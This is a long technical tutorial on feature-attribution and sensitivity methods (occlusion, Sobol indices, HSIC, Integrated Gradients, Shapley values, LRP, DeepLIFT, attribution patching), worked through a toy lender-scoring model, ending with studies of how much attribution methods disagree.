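Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. The result is often unlike the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in it. If the score drops, the cause may be the loss of evidence for the object, or it may be the square itself. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem when they reveal parts of an image on a blank canvas, where a classifier may label an oval region as a balloon.

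*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the gap with random pixel values instead of grey. This avoids a uniform patch, but static is no more natural. Blurring creates less false evidence because it leaves no hard edges, but it also removes less of the original image. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse shapes that remain. A small score after blurring may therefore mean either that the region is unimportant or that the blur didn't hide it.

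For tabular data, analysts often draw the replacement from other rows and average over many draws. Each value is realistic by itself, but the combination may not be. For example, a forty-year-old's record could contain a newborn's weight. Sarpong and Commey contrast this with drawing the missing features from their distribution given the remaining features, which keeps the input realistic. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent. The second requires an estimate of how every feature depends on every possible set of others, which is hard with many features. The second approach also changes what the scores mean. If the two guarantors were spouses who always promised the same share, replacing one spouse's promise would never change the input, because the replacement would always equal the other spouse's promise.

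The equivalent for images is to have a generative model fill the removed region with plausible content. This gives the most natural pictures but requires an extra model and at least one extra run per replacement. The filled region also reflects whatever that model learned. If it replaces a dog's face with another dog's face, the score barely changes.

The choice of fill-in changes the measured effect even when nothing is off-distribution. Suppose the promises in the lender's records are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Replacing both guarantors' promises with 0 lowers the output by 1 point, while replacing them with random draws from the records lowers it by 1/6 of a point on average. Replacing both with the average promise of 0.5 doesn't change the output, because two promises of half the loan still cover it.

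### Why anyone would treat the model as a closed box

Masking methods are the natural choice for someone who can't see inside the model, such as a company that uses another firm's network through a web interface. Fel and colleagues give this reason for using them. Some AI-safety researchers have a more speculative reason. Most work on interpreting neural networks studies the internals of current architectures, but the systems that eventually pose the greatest danger may be built differently. A method that needs only inputs and outputs would still apply to them. How much this matters depends on how likely such a change of architecture is and how hard it would be to adapt the internal methods, both of which are uncertain.

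One objection is that a method can use a model's internals and still carry over to new architectures, so a general method doesn't have to treat the model as a black box. Another is that it is difficult to say anything useful that holds for every possible system. And if current architectures become dangerous first, we need methods specific to them more urgently than general ones.

The most serious objection to input–output tests is that they show only how the model behaves on the inputs tried. An analyst who tested only applicants with one fully committed guarantor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the other guarantor. Anyone who could read the model's formula would see the mistake. A large neural network is much harder to read, but understanding part of its mechanism could in principle reveal when an untested behaviour will appear.

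Sceptics also point out that heatmaps have a poor record. Defenders of masking reasonably reply that the best-known failures involved certain gradient-based maps, some of which showed little more than an edge detector would. But masking has its own weakness, because it can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

Some people who favour masking think plain occlusion is enough and the elaborate versions add little. The guarantors are a counterexample in principle, but the evidence from real models is mixed. In tests that delete the highest-ranked pixels first and measure the remaining score, where lower is better, Petsiuk and colleagues got 0.142 for occlusion and 0.108 for RISE on one network. Fel and colleagues got 0.350 for occlusion on a similar network, worse than the 0.235 they got by deleting pixels at random. The large gap between the two occlusion scores suggests that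 the details of the set-up matter a great deal. When Fel and colleagues removed words from film reviews instead of pixels from images, occlusion beat every other method they tried.

### Sensitivity over a whole range of inputs

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the features at once over their plausible ranges. For the running example, we assume that a, b and c are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

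Morris screening is the cheapest of the standard methods. The analyst divides each feature's range into a few levels, starts at a random point on the resulting grid, and changes the features one at a time in random order, without resetting the earlier ones. Each step gives an elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the size of the step, Δ:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ

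One such path takes d + 1 runs and gives one effect per feature. With r paths, which take r(d + 1) runs, the analyst has r effects for each feature. She then computes the standard deviation of these effects and the mean of their absolute values. If the mean is near zero, she can probably ignore the feature. A large standard deviation means that the feature's effect depends on where she measures it.

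With four levels and steps of 2/3, the means over all possible moves are 0.5 for each guarantor and 0.3 for income. The standard deviations are 0.43 for each guarantor and 0.10 for income. Income has a nonzero standard deviation even though it doesn't interact with the other inputs, because its effect grows as income rises. Morris screening can't distinguish this kind of curvature from an interaction. Scholbeck and colleagues list a few uses of Morris screening close to machine learning, including a genomic prediction task, a crop model and a study of how training settings affect a model's performance.

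### Sobol indices

Sobol indices can separate interactions from everything else. They divide the variance of the output among the features and groups of features. The first-order index is the share that one feature explains without help from the others, and the total index adds every interaction that involves it:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The first-order index measures how much the output, averaged over the other features, varies as one feature changes. The total index measures how much of the output's variance remains when we fix all the other features.

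For the guarantor a, averaging over b and c gives

E[f | a] = 1.1 − (1 − a)²/2

The square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. Halving the square divides its variance by four, so a explains a variance of 1/45, or 0.0222, and b explains the same. Income enters only through 0.3c², which has variance 0.09 × 4/45 = 0.008. The first term, min(1, a + b), has variance 1/18, or 0.0556. The separate effects of a and b together contribute 2/45 to this variance, and their interaction contributes the remaining 1/90, or 0.0111. The total variance is 1/18 + 0.008 = 0.0636.

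Dividing by this total gives first-order indices of about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.13, and an interaction index of 0.17 for a and b, which together add up to 1. The total indices are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.13, which add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts once for each guarantor. The gap between a guarantor's first-order and total indices shows that the guarantor interacts with another input. Income's two indices are equal, so the curvature that showed up in Morris screening doesn't appear as an interaction here.

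Few models can be integrated by hand, so analysts estimate the indices from random samples. Fel and colleagues use the Jansen estimator. It draws two sets of N random inputs, A and B. For each feature i, it then makes a copy of A, called C⁽ⁱ⁾, in which only feature i takes its values from B:

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σⱼ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / Var(f)

This works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals the variance. Estimating all the first-order and total indices takes N(d + 2) runs, which is a large number when there are many features.

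### A bound from derivatives

If gradients are available, the mean squared derivative, νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²], is cheaper. It needs only one backward pass per random input, however many features there are. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1,

Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² Var(f))

The bound follows from the Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a curve over an interval of length 1 to its mean squared slope divided by π². The total index averages the variance of such curves, one for each setting of the other features.

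In the example, the derivative for a is 1 when a + b is below 1, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so ν is 0.5. For c, the derivative is 0.6c and ν is 0.12. The bounds are 0.80 for a, 0.80 for b and 0.19 for c.

| Measure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Total index | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Derivative bound on the total index | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

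A bound close to zero guarantees that a feature hardly matters, so derivatives are useful for deciding which features to ignore. But a feature with a large bound may not matter much either. For example, if we add a ripple in c to the score, 0.01 high with 100 waves between 0 and 1, the total index of c barely changes. Its bound, however, rises to more than 30, even though no index can exceed 1. The gradients of deep networks also fluctuate over tiny distances, so their mean squared derivatives may overstate importance in the same way.

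### Why independence matters

All of these calculations assumed that the features vary independently. Suppose again that the guarantors are spouses who always promise the same share, so b = a. Knowing a now means knowing b, so each guarantor's first-order index rises to 0.93. With 0.07 for income, the indices sum to 1.93, so they can't be shares of the variance. Each guarantor's total index falls to zero, because fixing all the other features also fixes that guarantor's promise and leaves no variance. When features are independent, a feature's total index is at least as large as its first-order index, but here it is smaller.

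An analyst can restore the arithmetic by sampling a and b independently, but she will then be averaging over couples who promise different amounts, which never occur in the data. This is the off-distribution problem again, and it is hard to avoid for a model trained on real records.

### Variance methods for a single image

A global method becomes local if the features it varies are the entries of a mask over one input. Fel and colleagues do this with Sobol indices. They lay an 11 × 11 grid over the image, so d is 121, and give each cell a value between 0 and 1 that dims it toward black. Estimating the total index of each cell with N = 32 takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. They draw the values from a sequence designed to cover the range evenly, which makes the estimates converge faster than ordinary random numbers would. With a 7 × 7 grid, the ranking after 1,000 runs had a rank correlation of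 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000, compared with 0.65 for RISE.

In the running example, dimming each feature from 1 toward a baseline of 0 produces the uniform values used above, so the Sobol attribution for the prediction at a = b = c = 1 is (0.52, 0.52, 0.13). This ranks the guarantors first and includes the interaction that occlusion missed. The first-order index gives each guarantor 0.35, while occlusion gives it 0, because the index averages over cases in which the other guarantor has already been dimmed. The two differ here even though Fel and colleagues describe the first-order index as approximating occlusion, on the grounds that both consider one region at a time.

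A variance has no sign, so a Sobol map can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version, which multiplies each total index by the sign of the region's occlusion score. In several tests on pictures with more than one object, it was better at pointing to the right one. It would fail for the guarantors, because their occlusion score is 0 and has no sign.

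The amount of masking also affects how well these methods perform. On film reviews, the standard settings removed half the words on average, often including the ones that supported the prediction, and the Sobol method did worse than occlusion. Fel and colleagues also reported results for one network with far fewer words removed, and there the two methods did about equally well.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replace variance with a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. They hide each patch of a 7 × 7 grid at random, with even odds, and ask whether the output's distribution depends on the patch being visible. With p masks, the estimate for patch i is

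HSICᵢ = tr(KHLH) / (p − 1)²

K is a p × p table that records, for each pair of masks, whether they treat patch i the same way. L records how similar the two outputs are, H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The score is high when masks that treat the patch the same way tend to give similar outputs. HSIC compares whole distributions, so it can detect a patch whose removal makes the output more variable without changing its average. A first-order Sobol index would miss such a patch.

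The main advantage of the HSIC method is that it needs fewer model runs. It uses the same p runs for every patch, whereas a Sobol estimate of similar accuracy needs about p(d + 2). Novello and colleagues used 764 runs in a fast version and 1,536 in a more accurate one. The fast version took about 1 second per image, compared with 5.3 seconds for the Sobol method and 8.4 for RISE. It matched or beat both in tests that delete pixels, but RISE did better in tests that add pixels to a blank image. Novello and colleagues suspect that the tests favour different kinds of map, since HSIC's maps are sharper and RISE's are more spread out.

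HSIC can also score pairs of patches. The interaction between two patches is their joint score minus their separate scores. This subtraction is valid only for certain choices of K, one of which Novello and colleagues derive. In a photograph of a puma, the strongest single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2, and the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2. A heatmap with one number per patch could not have shown this interaction. They chose this image as an illustration, and not every image has significant interactions.

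### Recent work on global measures

Researchers are also looking for ways to compute Sobol indices with less computation. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) varies the settings of a transformation applied to a fixed image and fits a polynomial to the classifier's output. The indices are calculated directly from the polynomial's coefficients, so the classifier has to run only enough times to fit the polynomial. Because the indices describe the polynomial, their accuracy for the classifier depends on how well the polynomial fits it.

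*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a measure based on individual conditional expectation curves, which show the output as one feature moves across its range and the others stay fixed. The method draws N curves for each feature, evaluates each at K points, and computes the standard deviation of the output along each curve. The mean of these standard deviations measures the feature's importance, and their spread indicates interactions. For d features, the method needs dNK model runs, more than total Sobol indices require, and it also assumes that the features are independent.

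In the running example, the mean is about 0.16 for each guarantor and 0.09 for income. These numbers are easier to interpret than shares of variance because they are in points of the lender's score. They also differ less, since variance squares every effect. By this measure, each guarantor is about 1.7 times as important as income, whereas its total index is more than four times as large.

The two measures can also rank features differently. Palar and colleagues test a function in which the sign of x₃ determines whether x₂ raises or lowers the output, with both between −1 and 1. Almost all the variance comes from their interaction, so both features have first-order indices near zero and tie with total indices of nearly 1. The curve-based measure ranks x₂ higher, at 2.9 against 2.5 for x₃, because moving x₂ always changes the output by the same amount, up or down, while moving x₃ matters little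 when x₂ is close to zero.

In a simulation of wind turbine fatigue, every measure tested ranked wind speed first. The curve-based measure ranked wind direction second, slightly ahead of wave height, but averaged Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features, gave wind direction only about half the importance of wave height.

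## From sensitivity to shares of the prediction

The applicant in the running example scores 1.3 points higher than an applicant with no guarantors and no income. Neither the gradient, (0, 0, 0.6), nor occlusion, (0, 0, 0.3), divides those points among the features. The methods in this section all try to do so by turning sensitivities into contributions. They differ mainly in where they measure the slope between the baseline and the input. The baseline is zero for every feature unless stated otherwise.

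### Gradient times input

The simplest conversion multiplies each derivative by the feature's distance from its baseline:

GIᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

With a zero baseline, the distance is the feature's value, which is why the method is called gradient times input. In a linear model, the gradient times the distance is exactly the feature's contribution. In any other model, the method assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way back to the baseline. All three features in the example are 1 above their baselines, so gradient times input gives the same numbers as the gradient, (0, 0, 0.6). As before, the guarantors get zero and income gets twice its actual effect. The total is 0.6, less than half of the 1.3 to be explained.

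The method began as a way to make heatmaps sharper. Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since the method multiplies the gradient by the image. A black pixel has value 0, so it always scores 0, even if the model responds to its blackness.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline:

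IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the actual input. In the example, all three features equal α along the line, so a + b = 2α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.5. Each guarantor's slope is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, averaging 0.5. Income's slope is 0.6α, which averages 0.3. The attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), which adds up to 1.3.

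Software replaces the integral with an average over a few points. With four points, at α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the slopes for a guarantor are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the slopes for income are 0.075, 0.225, 0.375 and 0.525. Their averages are again 0.5 and 0.3. A real network needs more points, often 20 or more, and each requires a forward and a backward pass.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) because of the chain rule. As α grows, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output. This argument requires the derivatives to exist at almost every point on the line. For min(a, b), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink where a = b, so neither derivative exists anywhere on it, and the software's convention for ties determines how the credit is divided between a and b.

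Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion also equals the feature's value times the average slope as only that feature moves from zero to its actual value. Occlusion therefore varies one guarantor while the other stays at full cover, where the slope is always zero. Integrated Gradients varies both together, so it passes through the region where the slope is not zero.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. They use differences in output instead of slopes. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is its average gain when the features arrive one at a time in random order:

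φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i. For guarantor a, there are four such sets:

| Features already present | Probability | Gain from adding a |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1 |
| b | 1/6 | 0 |
| c | 1/6 | 1 |
| b and c | 1/3 | 0 |

The average gain is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. The calculation for b is the same, and income adds 0.3 in every order, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). They always add up to the whole difference, because the gains in each order add up to it.

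The Shapley values match Integrated Gradients here only because both guarantors promise the same amount. If guarantor a promised twice the loan, Integrated Gradients would give guarantor a two thirds of the point and guarantor b one third, since a supplies two thirds of the cover at every step along the line. The Shapley values would still be a half each, because either guarantor alone secures the loan.

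Computing exact Shapley values for d features requires evaluating up to 2ᵈ combinations of them, about a million for 20 features, so analysts usually sample combinations instead. Sarpong and Commey note that a linear regression on masked inputs also gives the exact values with the right weights. This is the same procedure as LIME, except that those weights replace LIME's distance-based ones.

The formula leaves open what "present" means, so analysts face the same choice of replacement as with masking:

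| Replacement | v(S) | Absent features take |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | f(x_S, x′_rest) | their baseline values |
| Independent | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | values from other records, whatever the present features are |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | values that occur together with the present ones |

Suppose the lender's records also contain each applicant's tax bill, which is fully determined by income and is not an input to the model. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the income term averages 0.1. Fixed replacement gives income 0.3, and independent replacement gives it 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both give the tax bill 0. With conditional replacement, knowing either number reveals the other, so whichever is added first gets the full 0.2. Averaging over both orders gives each 0.1, so the tax bill gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

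That is a serious defect for somebody checking what a model uses, but it may be acceptable for somebody who wants to know which facts about an applicant predict the score. Independent replacement avoids the problem, but it runs the model on applicants whose tax bills don't match their incomes. SHAP, the most widely used version of Shapley values for models, has been ambiguous on this point from the start. Its original definition was conditional, but the usual software replaces features independently.

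### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output itself, working backward through the network. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the score. The algorithm then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one added to its input:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ / (bⱼ + Σₖ zⱼₖ)] · rⱼ

Here zⱼᵢ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j, and bⱼ is j's bias, a constant that the network adds to j's input. The small number ε, which gives the ε-rule its name, keeps the denominator away from zero.

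To apply LRP to the guarantors, we have to write the cap as a small network. For nonnegative promises, min(1, a + b) = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). At a = b = 1, the first ReLU outputs 2 and the second outputs 1. Their relevances are 2 and −1, since the second is subtracted. The first unit's relevance splits into 1 for each guarantor. The second unit's input is 1 + 1 − 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −1 for a, −1 for b and +1 for the bias. Each guarantor therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the bias gets the remaining relevance of 1. If a squaring unit handles income, its whole relevance of 0.3 goes to c, so LRP gives (0, 0, 0.3).

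DeepLIFT works backward in the same way but divides changes from a baseline. It runs the network twice, on the input and on the baseline, and starts from f(x) − f(x′). Its Rescale rule is

rᵢ = Σⱼ [(zⱼᵢ − z̄ⱼᵢ) / (Σₖ zⱼₖ − Σₖ z̄ⱼₖ)] · rⱼ

where a bar marks the value from the baseline run. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and can't absorb any credit. The second unit's input rises from −1 to 1 between the runs, and each guarantor causes half of that rise. Its relevance of −1 therefore splits into −0.5 each. With the 1 that each guarantor gets from the first unit, this leaves 0.5 each.

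| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Shapley values, fixed replacement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

### When the methods coincide

The backward methods look unrelated to gradients, but Ancona and colleagues proved that they follow the same chain rule. The only change is the slope they use at each nonlinearity φ, such as a ReLU, when its input is z:

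| Method | Slope at the nonlinearity |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | φ′(z) |
| LRP, ε-rule | φ(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) |

If every nonlinearity is a ReLU and ε is small enough to neglect, LRP equals gradient times input, because φ(z)/z, like the derivative, is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. If the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0, as with ReLU and tanh, LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. A ReLU network without biases meets both sets of conditions, so all three methods agree on it. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline agrees too, because scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. In a linear model, all of these methods also agree with occlusion.

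These conditions are strict. The lender's cap is built entirely from ReLUs, yet a single bias is enough to make LRP give (0, 0) where DeepLIFT gives (0.5, 0.5). DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are not equivalent in general either, because average slopes don't obey the chain rule. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was a close and much faster approximation of Integrated Gradients in most of the networks they tested.

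Other nonlinearities cause bigger problems. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so at z = 0.01 LRP's slope is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, LRP failed to give meaningful results for networks with sigmoids, and they suspect this mismatch is the reason.

Networks that multiply signals together fall outside the framework. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which equals 1 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and 0 at the zero baseline. Applying DeepLIFT's slopes gives each feature a contribution of 1, so the contributions add up to twice the change in output. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, which add up to the actual change.

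This matters more now than it did in 2017, because transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply signals in every layer. Attention multiplies information from each token by a weight that itself depends on the tokens, and many models also have gated layers. The normalisation steps divide by a quantity computed from the input. Applying LRP or DeepLIFT to a transformer requires extra rules for all these operations, such as those in AttnLRP, and the result may not match gradient times input.

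### The case for completeness

Completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), is attractive because it prevents a method from giving every feature an attribution of zero when the prediction differs from the baseline's. Gradient times input would give (0, 0, 0) for an applicant with two guarantors and no income, even though the score is 1. Completeness also puts attributions in the same unit as the prediction, so an attribution of 0.5 means half a point of the lender's score.

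Completeness alone is a weak requirement, however, since it fixes only the total. Assigning all 1.3 points to income would satisfy it. Its supporters therefore combine it with other axioms:

- Symmetry: features that play interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature the model ignores gets zero.
- Linearity: the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two models that always give the same output get the same attribution.

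Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, once v is chosen, his values are the only ones that satisfy completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. This is a strong argument for using them if one accepts the axioms. But it doesn't determine which v to choose, and the tax bill shows how much the values depend on that choice.

Methods that work backward through a network can violate implementation invariance. Suppose the lender rewrites its code to cap a's promise at the whole loan before adding b's and capping the sum. Every applicant's score stays the same. If a promises twice the loan and b promises the full loan, DeepLIFT attributes two thirds of the point to a under the original code but half under the new code. Integrated Gradients attributes two thirds to a under both.

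A complete attribution can still be wrong about the effect of removing some groups of features. Ancona and colleagues say that a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if the scores of every group of n features add up to the drop in output when that group is removed. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features, and occlusion satisfies the case n = 1. They prove that none of the methods they study satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is linear. In the example, the scores for a and b add up to 1, which is the loss if both guarantors withdraw. But a has a score of 0.5 even though nothing is lost if a withdraws alone, and a single score per feature can't represent both effects.

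### The impossibility theorem

Many people read a contribution as a prediction about what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this reading can be badly wrong for methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement. In the paper, "linear" means only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone.

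Together, the two properties completely determine the attribution for such a model. Feature j gets fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline, and the shape of the curve in between drops out. We can see the consequence by replacing the lender's income term with other curves:

| Income term | At c = 0 | At c = 1 | Attribution | Slope at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3c² | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
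| min(0.3, 0.6c) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9c − 0.6c² | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Every complete and linear method attributes 0.3 to income in all three cases. Yet earning a little more would help the applicant in one case, make no difference in another and hurt her in the third, so she can't tell from that number whether it would help.

The theorem generalises this to any two ways the output might behave as a feature varies over a range around its current value, such as rising and falling. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and tries to tell which behaviour the model has. Her success rate for each behaviour is her rate on the model where she does worst. The theorem states that the two rates add up to at most 1, and flipping a coin already achieves exactly 1.

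It rests on two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range in question, which is normally true. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave as specified inside the range and vary freely outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The theorem rules out inferring a model's local sensitivity to a feature from that feature's contribution. Complete attributions can still be right about contributions. In the table, income does account for 0.3 points relative to an income of zero. Second-hand accounts sometimes overstate the result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's axioms.

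The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because none of them is complete. It doesn't cover SHAP with conditional replacement either, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there. They also prove that the gradient can always be used to tell correctly whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded how the output responded. They then tested how well the attributions predicted the direction of the response and whether it was unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME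 did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, which is a hard case, and attributions to larger regions might do better.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. To learn whether a somewhat higher income would raise the score, one can run the model at somewhat higher incomes. For one feature, this takes a handful of runs and no attribution. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, if its output can't change too steeply. An attribution can still be useful for deciding which of many features to test.

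### Attribution inside a language model

The same calculations work on a network's internal parts. Researchers who want to know which components of a language model produce a behaviour often run it on two prompts that call for different answers. They then replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure how far the model's preference for the first answer falls. This is occlusion with a realistic replacement, and like occlusion it needs a separate run for every component. Gradient times input estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

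Score of component u = (u(first prompt) − u(second prompt)) · ∂ℓ/∂u at the first prompt

where ℓ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. Applied to internal activations in this way, gradient times input is known as attribution patching. It has the same weakness as before, because a component whose effect has saturated gets a score near zero.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution patching and its relatives with a method that learns the scores. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the algorithm picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components at their values from the first prompt, and moves the others toward their values from the second. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the original answer. Because k keeps changing, the scores have to rank the components well for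 every k. The method is closely related to the older ones, since after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to Integrated Gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus their average.

On the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the learned scores averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The learned scores also did significantly better than every other method in the paper's own tests, including attribution patching, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP. The rankings from the gradient methods that performed poorly differed from the learned rankings mainly on the MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately, and much less on the attention heads.

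The size of the lead is hard to interpret. The benchmark measures how much of the logit difference remains when only the top components keep their original values, averaged over different numbers of components. That difference can far exceed its original size, so a score of 5.6 doesn't mean the ordering is nearly three times as faithful as the runner-up's. The learned method was also trained to maximise nearly the same quantity. On a second measure, which counts how often a small set of components still gives the right answer, the learned method's default version beat Integrated Gradients for some kinds of component and came slightly behind for others. A version trained more on small sets did better than Integrated Gradients.

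Arora and colleagues note that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method, which is neither complete nor linear and optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. As a result, though, its scores are no longer shares of any single prediction. They rank components by their usefulness for a task over a whole set of prompts.

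## Why methods disagree about the same prediction

For the applicant in the running example, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.6), while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Both calculations are correct, but the gradient ranks income above the guarantors and Integrated Gradients does the reverse, so the rank correlation between the two attributions is −1. Methods often disagree about real models too, though how much they disagree depends partly on how one measures agreement.

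### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies what they count as a disagreement. All but one said that the raw numbers from different methods can't be compared directly, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of quantity. They usually looked at the top five to ten features, and most cared about which features appeared there, in what order and with what signs.

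The researchers turned these answers into measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when choosing the k:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k that both lists include.
- Rank agreement is the fraction that both lists include at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the fraction that both lists include with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

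Rank correlation compares how two methods order all the features, or only those the user selects. For d features without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 Σ δᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)), where δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. A simpler alternative, pairwise rank agreement, is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Suppose two methods explain a loan score as follows:

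| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Income | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Savings | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With k = 3, the top features under both methods are debt, income and savings, so feature agreement is 1. Debt and income have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 2/3. Only savings has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3, and because its sign differs, signed rank agreement is 0. Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.8. Reporting only one of these figures could make the two lists look identical or completely different.

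The measures also have different chance levels. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on a dataset with seven features, where any two top-five lists share at least three features and random lists share 71% of their features on average. Rank agreement is much stricter, since two random orderings of seven features match at a given position only one time in seven. If a single feature moves from last place to first, all the others shift down and rank agreement drops to zero.

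### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on masked inputs. They used two tabular datasets. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by twenty. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of boosted trees on each dataset, but applied the gradient-based methods only to the first two models. They also explained the predictions of a recurrent network that sorts news by topic and a standard image classifier, ResNet-18.

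| Model | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, COMPAS | all 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| News classifier | most pairs | rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words |
| News classifier | LIME with the others | rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News classifier | KernelSHAP with the others | rank correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Image classifier | LIME with KernelSHAP, on patches | rank correlation of 0.90 |
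| Image classifier | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, on pixels | rank correlation of 0.001 |

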